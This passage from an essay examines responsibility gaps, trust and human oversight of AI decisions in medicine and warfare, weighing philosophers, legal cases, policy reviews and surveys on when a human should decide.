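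The second premise is weaker than it looks, because someone can control a risk without being able to predict each outcome. In the earlier invented example, the hospital's AI missed five tumours in every 1,000 scans. The managers don't know which five patients will suffer, but they know the risk they are choosing, as a surgeon knows that a few patients in every hundred will bleed. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But people ordinarily blame or excuse someone according to whether the risk they ran was reasonable, and that doesn't require a guarantee. The managers therefore deserve blame if the risk was unreasonable, but perhaps nobody does if it was reasonable.

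Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher (2022) discusses in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, would say that there is then no gap, because it makes no sense to demand a culprit where nobody fits the description. That seems right for tumours that no radiologist could have seen, but it is less satisfying for the four out of five that a competent radiologist would have caught. If a radiologist had missed one of those, the family could have blamed that person for carelessness, but once careful managers have switched to the AI, the family can blame no one for the same mistake. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of this dispute to an older one about how far resentment and similar reactions should shape our idea of responsibility. The family will probably feel resentment either way, and philosophers disagree about whether that resentment needs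 a proper target.

### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The fullest defence of the third premise concerns war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI identifies the soldiers correctly. It has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but those reasons don't justify the killing. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

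Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that fall in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more a weapon chooses for itself, the more the officer is blamed for a choice the officer didn't make.

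The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible must include the possibility of punishing them, and that punishment must make them suffer. Docking a robot's wages or damaging its circuits would count as punishment only if its suffering mattered to us as a person's does, so that we would owe it an apology if it turned out to be innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be responsible for their actions.

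Sparrow's argument from a responsibility gap to a ban needs a further premise, that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He sees this as the minimum respect an army owes its enemies. The rule is plausible for war but a poor one for hospitals, where patients die every day through nobody's fault without anyone concluding that surgery should stop. In the same invented example, the radiologists missed ten tumours, two of them through carelessness, while the AI missed five. Insisting on radiologists so that someone can be blamed would leave five more patients with undetected cancer, and someone would be to blame in only two of the ten missed cases.

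Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would work only in the short to medium term. Air combat may become too fast for human approval, and an enemy can jam the link between the weapon and its operator. Even before then, a pilot may be choosing among icons that an AI has already labelled "friend" or "foe". If a label is wrong, the pilot has technically made the decision, but based it on an AI decision that the pilot couldn't check.

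### Whether deployers can fill the gap

A common reply is that whoever puts the system to work is responsible for what it does. Danaher describes several versions. Sven Nyholm compares people who use autonomous machines with people who supervise other people, and others compare them with the owners of trained animals. Ezio Di Nucci goes further and denies that anyone can get rid of responsibility by delegating to a machine. Managers who divide a hospital's budget between treatments are responsible for the result, and he doesn't see why letting a machine divide it should make them less responsible.

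In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. An officer could agree to explain the robots' actions, resign over them or go to prison, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. A man who promises to accept the punishment for anything his brother does may go to prison if the brother robs a bank, but he hasn't become a robber. Deployers can therefore fill the gap in compensation and most of the gap in answerability. They deserve blame only for their own wrongdoing, such as using the system on patients for whom nobody had tested it.

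### The same gap in large organisations

Long before machines could learn, large organisations also caused harm for which no single person deserved the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one example in detail, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It began when two maintenance workers accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The emergency system started, but a relief valve jammed open and let water drain away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left a valve shut after a test two days before, and no indicator in the control room was connected to it.

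The control room also had no direct reading of the water level. The operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and turned off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The operators had acted sensibly on wrong information, so the newspapers that blamed human error were right only in a narrow sense. The designers, managers and regulators had each contributed a defect that would probably have been harmless alone.

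This history is a good argument against the view that a responsibility gap makes AI uniquely unacceptable. Blame gets lost in large organisations too, and societies haven't abolished them. They fine companies, hold inquiries and regulate later plants more strictly. The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because the public still found people to blame for Three Mile Island and largely chose the wrong ones. Investigators there could at least question everyone who had made a choice. When an AI makes one of the choices, investigators can test the system and inspect its records, but they can't rely on its own account of its reasoning.

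### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Danaher thinks that a responsibility gap is sometimes good. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option breaks an important obligation. Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors had only one ventilator for two patients who needed it. A rule, such as favouring whoever is likely to live longer, may identify the better option, but the doctor still fails the other patient and may carry the guilt for years.

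People deal with tragic choices by pretending they aren't tragic, handing them to someone else, or making them and living with the consequences. Handing them to another person only moves the distress. Danaher suggests handing some of them to machines, which, as far as anyone can tell, don't suffer from having made them. This helps only if people don't then look for someone to blame. For example, a doctor who lets a machine decide gains very little if the patient's family can still accuse the doctor of switching it on.

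He limits delegation to choices that are really tragic and to systems that are reliable and able to weigh the values at stake, and he says people shouldn't delegate so much that they lose the habit of moral choice. He accepts that a lottery may do just as well as a machine when the claims are equal. A machine would be more useful for dividing a budget among many hospitals, where the claims are unequal and too many for anyone to hold in mind.

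Danaher argues, against Di Nucci, that choosing a decision-maker is different from making the decision. Two people who sensibly appoint an arbitrator aren't responsible for the ruling in the way the arbitrator is. He also says that it is often unfair to blame anybody for a tragic choice. That seems true, but it weakens the case for handing the choice to a machine. If the doctor with one ventilator did nothing wrong, people could stop blaming the doctor and leave the choice with them. Danaher replies that habits of blame are strong, and that machines might finally break them. Perhaps they would, but at Three Mile Island people blamed the nearest operators for a largely automated failure.

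The danger is that companies will call any awkward decision tragic. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did something similar when it pointed to the complexity of its advertising system after the system offered advertisers anti-Semitic categories. He would require open discussion before anyone delegates a tragic choice, and would use public insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. Although he gives up blame, the people who approved the arrangement would still have to justify it.

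### Handing decisions to expert robots

In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a defined set of tasks better than the average human expert. Their model was Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Under evidence-based medicine, doctors should do whatever the best evidence supports. Evidence that the robot gets better results is therefore a reason to follow it, just as a good trial is a reason to prefer one drug to another. Millar and Kerr call this the "normative pull" of evidence.

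Millar and Kerr consider an emergency in which a doctor and a robot disagree and nobody has time to find out why. Sometimes the doctor will overrule the robot and save the patient. They attribute this to moral luck, because the doctor could not have told this case from those in which overruling the robot would have killed the patient. They mention a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a human who is right seven times out of ten. If there are only two possible diagnoses, and the robot and the doctor make mistakes independently, they will disagree in 34 cases out of 100. The robot will be right in 27 of those and the doctor in 7, so a doctor who always overruled the robot would correct 7 misdiagnoses and introduce 27.

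The argument works well against a hunch but badly against a doctor who has noticed that the scan belongs to a different patient, since the robot's record doesn't show how it performs on the wrong scan. Millar and Kerr accept that some errors are obvious, as when Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about American airports. They add, fairly, that a doctor who is wrong may also feel that the robot's error is obvious.

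When a patient sues over a doctor's wrong diagnosis, a court ordinarily hears how the doctor reached it and asks other experts whether the reasoning was sound. If a robot made the diagnosis, the hospital may be able to say only that the robot had a better record than its doctors. Millar and Kerr call this a paradox because the hospital chose the robot out of a belief in acting on evidence, but now has no evidence to explain the decision that harmed the patient.

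The paradox comes mostly from confusing why the hospital used the robot with why the robot misread this scan. The robot's record is an excellent reason to have used it, but it doesn't explain the error. Newer models will write an explanation on request, but it may not describe how they reached the result. People's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too, but a doctor can usually say whether they looked at the left lung.

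### Whether somebody must be punishable

Sparrow and others think that responsibility means little unless somebody can suffer for getting things wrong. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The familiar argument that doctors should decide because they can lose their licence is a professional version of it.

Nonalgorithmic compares a doctor's licence with the one that the Cicero Institute's model act would give to a company. A medical board can question and discipline a doctor, and require them to explain a choice. A state could fine the company or take away its licence, but software would have made the decision. The author, a physician, thinks patients would lose something as a result.

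How much they would lose depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to make decision-makers careful, companies respond to fines, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy of its system, whereas a doctor who fears punishment improves only their own work. If it is meant to protect patients, suspending a company's licence can stop the faulty system everywhere on the same day. But a state would hesitate to suspend a company that its pharmacies relied on for half their prescription renewals. Allensworth found that medical boards hesitate too, and watched them forgive established doctors. The owners of a ruined company can also start another.

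It is much harder for a company to deserve punishment than for a person. A fine falls on shareholders who may never have heard of the scan, while a doctor who carelessly missed the tumour can be ashamed and apologise to the family. But this difference matters only if the doctor did something wrong. If the AI read the scan and the doctor's name was merely on the paperwork, taking away the doctor's licence would satisfy the demand for a culprit by punishing someone who wasn't at fault.

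Regulators can make a person punishable without reserving the decision to that person. England's Solicitors Regulation Authority did so when it made named solicitors accountable for everything Garfield's software produces. The threat of punishment gives those solicitors a strong reason to insist on good testing, and it is fair as long as they have the power to insist. The American Medical Association proposed a similar principle in a paper on liability in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the association would assign accountability based on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they build, hospitals for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise.

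### Signing without being able to judge

The same principle is a problem for the popular compromise in which an AI proposes and a doctor approves. A doctor deserves blame for approving a wrong answer only if they could have recognised that it was wrong and could have stopped it. That condition is easy to meet while the AI makes mistakes that radiologists catch, but as it improves, more of its remaining mistakes are likely to be ones they miss. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the extreme case of a tool that detects tumours from pixel patterns no human eye can see. The hospital would have bought the tool to do what its radiologists couldn't, so they would be poorly placed to check its work.

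Matthias noticed a related problem in 2004. One of his examples was a system that diagnosed lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would defeat the system's purpose, because a place with such an expert wouldn't need the system. A hospital with plenty of radiologists can keep this check for longer, but a radiologist's signature may mean little once the radiologist has no independent way to tell whether a diagnosis is right.

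Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it. Her recent example is the Uber test car that killed a woman wheeling her bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Htin recounts that Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

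The driver had been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some blame. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that was the job Uber had given her. Htin thinks a law that requires a person to do a task no one can do reliably in effect requires that person to fail. Social workers who use software to predict child abuse face another form of this problem. If they overrule the software and a child dies, people will ask why they ignored the data, and if they follow it and it proves biased, people will blame them for enforcing the bias.

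Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on human approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

| What the policy emphasises | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Any nominal human step gets round the rule |
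| Human discretion over the result | 14 | People often overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | The policies set no standard for what is meaningful |

Green cites cases in which people trusted algorithms too much and cases in which they trusted them too little. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges using software that estimates the risk of releasing defendants before trial often rejected its recommendations to release people, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania corrected many of an algorithm's errors. But he concludes that the policies mostly legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the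 human in charge.

Those studies involved older software, but errors in ChatGPT's advice also misled trained doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, and then asked them to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. They were not rubber-stamping the advice, since they had other sources and were free to ignore it.

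Reviewers behave differently when an organisation wants speed. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for, and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting misleading and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already been treated.

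The software was a simple matching program, so the episode is little evidence about the accuracy of AI. It does show how easily a company can supply a human decision if the law requires only a doctor's approval. A patient who asked why Cigna had refused to pay for a test could have learned the doctor's name, but the doctor could not have given a reason without opening the file for the first time. The doctors could have refused to sign, and most were presumably competent to judge the claims, so they may deserve some blame. But they lacked time, and Cigna decided how much time they had. Utah's draft test of meaningful review would reject such an arrangement because it does not count a rushed reviewer as a reviewer.

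Green would go further than defining reviews better, and would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use for important decisions, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start. People would then make their main decision when choosing the system, when they can take months, rather than in individual cases, where a reviewer may have only a second.

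### What answerability can reserve

The duty to compensate does not weaken as AI improves, because a hospital can still owe a family money when its system fails, however rarely that happens. This duty requires a person or institution to be liable, but it does not require a human to make the decision. Blame becomes harder to assign as AI improves, because the system makes fewer mistakes that a human reviewer could have caught, and managers have a better excuse for having trusted it. A legislature could keep people blameworthy by requiring them to decide without AI, but it would have to accept worse results.

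Answerability is stable too, and it reserves some decisions to humans. Managers can't honestly justify a system to a bereaved family unless they, or people they can call on, understood the evidence and chose to rely on it. Someone must have decided which patients the system may handle, which mistakes are tolerable and what would make the hospital switch it off. If the managers let another AI decide these things and signed its recommendation unread, they would be in the same position as the Cigna doctors. They may take the AI's advice, even when it understands the evidence better than they do, but they have to understand the advice well enough to defend it. These decisions are few, and managers have time to consider them.

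A legislature could go further and require a person who can give reasons for each decision, as Florida does when it expects an engineer to defend the choices behind a sealed plan. That rule would also stay the same as AI improved, and it would reserve far more decisions to humans. But the legislature would have to justify giving people a human explanation of their own case even if they get worse decisions as a result. The justification is fairly strong when an agency stops somebody's benefits, because that person has to know the grounds to challenge them. It is weaker for a medical scan, because most patients would probably care more about having a tumour found than about having a person explain the result.

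## Trust as a reason for human decision

A patient who has read the trial results may still say they would trust a doctor with their scan but not a machine. If they mean that the doctor is more likely to be right, they are making the competence argument, and better results for the AI could change their mind. But they may mean that trust requires something other than good results.

### Relying and trusting

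People rely on many things they don't trust. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier thought that trusting someone means relying on their good will, which leaves you vulnerable if they have none. It also usually means giving them limited discretion. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because the parents entrusted him only with the child's care.

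Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews, proposed in 2014 that trust depends on commitment rather than good will. Good will may be too much to expect of a surgeon, who can dislike a patient and still operate with great care. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* discusses her account, on which you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to keep it. Commitments may be unspoken, and some come with a job. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* illustrates this with a patient who wants opioids. A doctor who neglects the patient's health breaks a commitment, but one who suggests another treatment doesn't, because doctors don't undertake to supply opioids.

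Hawley thought that you distrust someone if you believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to keep it. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* corrects this with a counterexample. Ethel turns down Alice's offer to water her plants because another friend, Alistair, has been having a hard time and would benefit from the task. Ethel doesn't distrust Alice, since she has no doubt that Alice would do it. Similarly, a patient who asks for a doctor instead of the hospital's AI may have no doubts about the AI and just want to talk to a person.

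### Whether an AI or its owner can make a commitment

If trust depends on good will, it is hard to see how anyone could trust current AI systems. *Data over dialogue* (2025) cites the political scientist Russell Hardin, who said he would not trust an automaton, even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily.

Hawley's account looks more promising for AI because it doesn't require any particular motive. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, consider whether a cancer-detecting AI has a commitment to find tumours because its designers built it for that. They object that a system could be designed to crash whenever it receives a scan of a common tumour. It would keep its supposed commitments by doing what its design specifies, but nobody would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp propose instead that an AI's obligations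 come from its function, much as a heart that doesn't pump blood is malfunctioning. A trustworthy AI is then one with a strong disposition to meet those obligations.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have obligations in the relevant sense. They see trusting someone as a way of treating them as a person, and they leave open whether an AI could ever be a person. Their doubt seems reasonable. An alarm clock has a function too, and someone who misses a train because it didn't ring may be furious without feeling betrayed. Simion and Kelp describe what a hospital should want from an AI, but this is closer to reliability than to what Baier and Hawley meant by trust.

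The hospital or the developer may be able to make the commitment instead. Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group, partly because she thought that anger at a company is really anger at its members or at wider social structures. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that to be a proper object of trust, a group need only be able to take on commitments, act on them and respond to reasons that other people give it. Companies do all three when they sign contracts, change their practices to comply and negotiate with a union. Trust in a company is also not always just trust in its staff. A patient may go on trusting a hospital after everyone they knew there has left, or distrust one whose conscientious nurses can't overcome its bureaucracy.

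Bennett seems right, and his conclusion weakens the trust argument for human decisions. A hospital that agrees to care for a patient has made a commitment, whether a radiologist or an AI reads the scan. If its managers knowingly bought an untested system and hid the fact, the patient could fairly feel betrayed. But a company can avoid making a commitment, as Doctronic tried to do by disclaiming malpractice liability. The need for somebody who can betray the patient is therefore a good reason to make an institution take responsibility for the AI, but not a reason to make a person read the scan.

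### Evidence for people who cannot judge quality

Legal rules about trust make at least three demands of a professional: evidence of reliability, loyalty to the client and, sometimes, a personal relationship.

Clients mostly can't judge the work themselves, so they need evidence of its quality, and a licence supplies some. An independent audit could do the same for an AI, perhaps better, since an auditor can test the system on 10,000 old scans, far more than a radiologist would read for a test. The test has to resemble the work. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warns that good benchmark results often don't carry over to real use. But if an AI outperforms doctors in the hospital's own conditions, clients have the evidence they need, so the need for evidence isn't a reason to reserve the decision for a person.

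In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) defines trust in AI entirely as a property of this kind of reliance. Trust is greater when people can rely on a system efficiently with little monitoring. On this view, a hospital that checks 2% of an AI's readings trusts it more than one that checks them all, and the trust is appropriate if the system's real abilities justify it. Managers can measure trust defined this way, but the definition leaves out the possibility of betrayal, which may be what the patient who wants a doctor cares about.

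Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also starts from evidence. In *JAMA Health Forum* on 24 September 2026, he set out six principles for overseeing AI agents that order tests and change prescriptions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) discusses these principles. The first two respond to proposals to license such agents as if they were clinicians, an approach that Penn LDI associates with Eric Bressman and several colleagues. Sharfstein replies that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician. He therefore argues that regulators should check the company's promotional claims independently and pay close attention to the conditions in which people use the product.

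The point about scale holds even for a very accurate agent. A hypothetical doctor who sees 20 patients a day and makes a serious mistake with 1% of them harms one patient every five days. An agent with a tenth of the doctor's error rate that treats 200,000 patients a day harms 200 of them. The agent's patients are still better off on average than they would have been with the doctor. But if the mistakes have one cause, nobody should wait for individual complaints to reveal it, and somebody must be able to withdraw the agent quickly.

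The same software can be safe in one setting and risky in another. Sharfstein gives the example of an agent that adjusts blood-pressure medicine. Patients may reasonably come to trust it if their own doctor recommended it, but it may be riskier if anyone can use it without an established doctor. He wants clinicians and professional bodies to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how far patients may use it directly. He adds that talking to a counselling agent may help in moderation but do harm at more than 12 hours a day.

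Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, thinks this shows why a clinician is needed, since the software cannot tell moderate use from excessive use. That argument is weak because counting hours is relatively easy for a computer. Getting a company to act on the count is harder if it earns more when people keep talking. Sharfstein's phrase "sold for profit" is more useful because it concerns loyalty, which no accuracy test can measure.

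### Loyalty to the dependent person

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or solicitor, is someone the law requires to put another person's interests before their own in a particular matter. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Lord Justice Millett said that a fiduciary's distinguishing obligation is loyalty, and that incompetence alone does not breach it.

*Boardman v Phipps* (1966) shows that this duty depends little on results. A family trust owned shares in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had gained while acting for the trust to buy control of the company for themselves. They improved the business and made a lot of money for both the trust and themselves. The House of Lords held by three to two that they had to give up their own profit, less an allowance for their work, even though they had acted honestly.

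English judges have been reluctant to treat doctors as fiduciaries in general, but American courts have gone further. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a patient's cells to develop a valuable cell line. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor must tell patients about any research or financial interest that might affect their medical judgment.

Better performance doesn't make an AI loyal in this sense, because an AI that predicts patients' outcomes perfectly could still be tuned to serve someone else's interests. Wachter (2026), who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* that most clinical decisions have several defensible answers. He describes a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no worrying symptoms. Nearly every guideline advises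 against an MRI scan, but an AI tuned to protect the hospital from lawsuits or to raise its income might recommend one anyway. An AI tuned to an insurer's interests could instead steer doctors away from expensive drugs that would help.

*Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma* (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026) reports that some patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to predict when their rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using the tool in coverage decisions. Humana faces a similar case.

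Wachter's remedy, according to Owens and Bettelheim, is for the tool to offer clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each. That helps a doctor who has time to read them. Lawmakers could also control who owns the tool. Many American states already restrict companies from owning medical practices or employing doctors, to keep investors from interfering with medical judgment, and most states stop people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms. A similar rule could prevent an insurer from owning the AI that recommends treatment, or stop developers from charging by the prescription. Investors often get around the medical rules by owning a separate company that manages the doctors' practice. But AI would make one kind of enforcement easier, because a regulator could give a system the same patient a thousand times, change only the insurer and see whether the advice changed,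 which it couldn't do with a doctor.

Loyalty to one patient also needs limits. Wachter imagines an Alzheimer's drug that costs $250,000 a year and delays decline by several months. An AI that recommended everything that might help would always include this drug, and he thinks this would eventually bankrupt the country. In England a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses in advance whether a new drug is worth its cost to the health service. A doctor or an AI can then be loyal to the patient within openly set limits.

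The demand for loyalty does not weaken as AI becomes more accurate, but it doesn't always favour people. A doctor who is paid for each scan gains from ordering one, just as a hospital gains when its AI orders one. But an employer who wants a thousand doctors to act against their patients has to persuade each of them, and some will refuse or tell a journalist, whereas the owner of an AI can change every copy overnight. That difference is a good reason to keep independent doctors involved while outsiders can't check how a system has been tuned, and a weaker one once they can.

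### The relationship itself

Some rules require a professional to have met the client. American federal law, for instance, ordinarily requires a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs online. The rule was meant to stop internet pharmacies from selling drugs to anyone who filled in a form, and regulators suspended much of it during the Covid pandemic. The American Medical Association claims more broadly that the relationship between doctor and patient is valuable in its own right.

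The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August, lists five responsibilities that it expects doctors to keep however technology develops:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- stewarding the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession

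According to Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026), the AMA developed the list with the Digital Medicine Society and published it soon after Emanuel and Khosla's essay on autonomous AI. The association accepts that individual tasks will change and says it isn't trying to preserve every task doctors perform today. It writes that patients will keep relying on doctors for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide.

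An obvious objection is that the list serves the profession. Three of the five responsibilities concern doctors' position in medicine, namely leading its evolution, stewarding its technology and advancing the profession. The framework also gives doctors a central part in defining which responsibilities "should remain physician-led", although they have a financial interest in the answer. It also states that the responsibilities will not change, without describing any evidence that could show one of them had become unnecessary. The AMA can fairly reply that doctors know where new technology fails patients, and that somebody has to preserve enough independent expertise to notice. Those are good reasons to consult doctors, but they don't justify letting doctors decide which responsibilities remain theirs.

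Human connection is the item least open to this objection, because patients want it too. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues help explain what an AI may lack. Whether conduct is honest depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer in court may honestly keep quiet about facts that hurt her client, though the same silence might be dishonest elsewhere. AI systems have no such settled role. A patient may not know whether a health chatbot is acting as a doctor, a reference book or a salesman, or therefore what to expect of it. A legislature could partly fix this by defining the role. But if trust means treating someone as a person, and an AI isn't a person, no improvement in its advice will provide that kind of relationship.

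Philosophers will probably go on disagreeing about that, but the hospital can settle many cases without an answer. Most patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, so they lose no relationship if an AI reads it, and a doctor they know can still explain the result. The relationship would require a human decision only where deciding together is part of it. One likely case is a doctor who has treated a dying patient for 20 years and discusses with her whether to stop treatment. Even then, another patient might prefer to ask a machine at two in the morning, without embarrassment. A right to a human conversation would suit both patients better than a rule that required one for everybody.

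### Deferring to an AI as an expert

Doctors also have to decide how far to trust an AI, especially when its answer differs from theirs. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views. The first, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a reliably superior AI should replace the doctor's own reasons. The second, a "total evidence" view, is that the output should count as one very weighty reason among the rest.

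The argument for replacement is that if an AI has been right more often than you have, you will do best by adopting its answers, and mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended a similar view about human experts.

Lange objects that even a superior expert may not know everything the doctor knows. An AI's impressive record may lead the doctor to assume that it has already considered a fact it never received. Many systems also give no usable reasons, so a doctor who drops their own reasoning has nothing to put in its place, and they rarely show the hesitation that would warn a colleague. He therefore recommends deferring by default but withholding deference in four situations:

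- The question is outside the area in which somebody has validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The doctor has independent evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The two views often lead to the same decision. In Millar and Kerr's example, the robot is right nine times out of ten and the doctor seven, so a doctor who weighs both opinions correctly will follow the robot, as if its answer had replaced their own. But the doctor might learn something, such as that the patient took the wrong tablets that morning, that makes them right 99% of the time in cases like this one. If the two possible diagnoses were equally likely beforehand and the mistakes are independent, the odds are 11 to 1 in the doctor's favour when the doctor and robot disagree.

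Weighing is better than replacement if doctors can tell which cases are of the second kind. The trials in which doctors using AI did worse than AI alone suggest they often can't. Lange thinks his view gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on morality or politics, because somebody has to notice when deference is unsafe. He also accepts that the doctor may give the AI the new fact and ask again. As systems get better at using such information, a doctor may contribute more by telling the AI about the tablets than by overruling it, and a nurse or the patient could tell it too.

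### What people accept now

Surveys find that many people are reluctant to rely on medical AI. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In an experiment published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. Forty per cent signed up when told that a doctor would do it and 26% when told that a computer would, although the researchers gave the same accuracy for both.

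The reluctance can change. In an experiment Christopher Robertson and colleagues reported in 2023, about 2,700 Americans imagined choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic. When the results were weighted to match the population, 52.9% chose the human and 47.1% the AI. Hearing from their family doctor that the AI had proved more accurate raised the odds of choosing it by about half.

People may also distrust the institution more than the software. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt reported in 2025 that about 66% of 2,039 American adults surveyed in 2023 had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

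In three experiments published in 2025, with 288 participants in total, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either. Attitudes toward AI judges may be different. Benjamin Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that Americans considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge, but the gap narrowed if the AI held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand.

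All these answers come from people who had used weaker AI than today's, or none, and most of them concerned imaginary cases.

### Trust that is deserved

A legislature could reserve to humans the decisions that most people don't want AI to make. That would respect public opinion, but the list would change whenever opinion did. If 60% of people objected to AI diagnosis this year and only 45% did in five years, the law would reserve diagnosis now and release it then. Robertson's experiment suggests that evidence of greater accuracy can change people's minds. Advertising can change them too. Wachter told his readers that companies build the chatbots patients use for health advice "to be sticky", and a company that made its product pleasant enough could get a decision removed from the list without making the product any safer.

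Whether an AI deserves trust is a different question, which depends on whether it is reliable for these patients, whose interests it serves, and whether somebody has made a commitment that patients can enforce. People can trust an AI too much. In a 2025 study by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 participants rated even the AI medical answers that doctors had judged inaccurate about as trustworthy as answers written by doctors. People can also trust an AI too little, but Lange points out that distrust is reasonable when a system has a poor record or a known bias. For example, Black patients would have been right to distrust the program that chose people for extra care by predicting their health costs, regardless of survey results for everyone else.

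Present attitudes still matter to the hospital, because treatment works only if patients accept it. Suppose an AI would choose the right drug for 950 of 1,000 patients and a doctor for 900, but 70% of patients would take what the AI prescribed and 85% what the doctor prescribed. Then 665 patients would take the right drug if the AI prescribed, and 765 if the doctor did. The managers would have a good reason to keep the doctor prescribing for now. They would also have a reason to show patients the AI's results and explain who profits from it. If that persuaded enough patients to take what the AI prescribed, the reason for keeping the doctor would disappear.

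## Reasons that do not depend on who decides better

An outcome-independent reason for a human to decide is one that would remain even if an AI reached better results. If a hospital showed its patients that its AI reads scans more accurately than its radiologists, many of them might stop asking for a radiologist. A defendant could accept that an AI judge is more accurate than a human one and still object, but would need an outcome-independent reason. Four candidates are people's equal standing, limits on who may rule, acts that only a particular person can perform, and control over what people hand over to machines.

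### Judges who could be defendants

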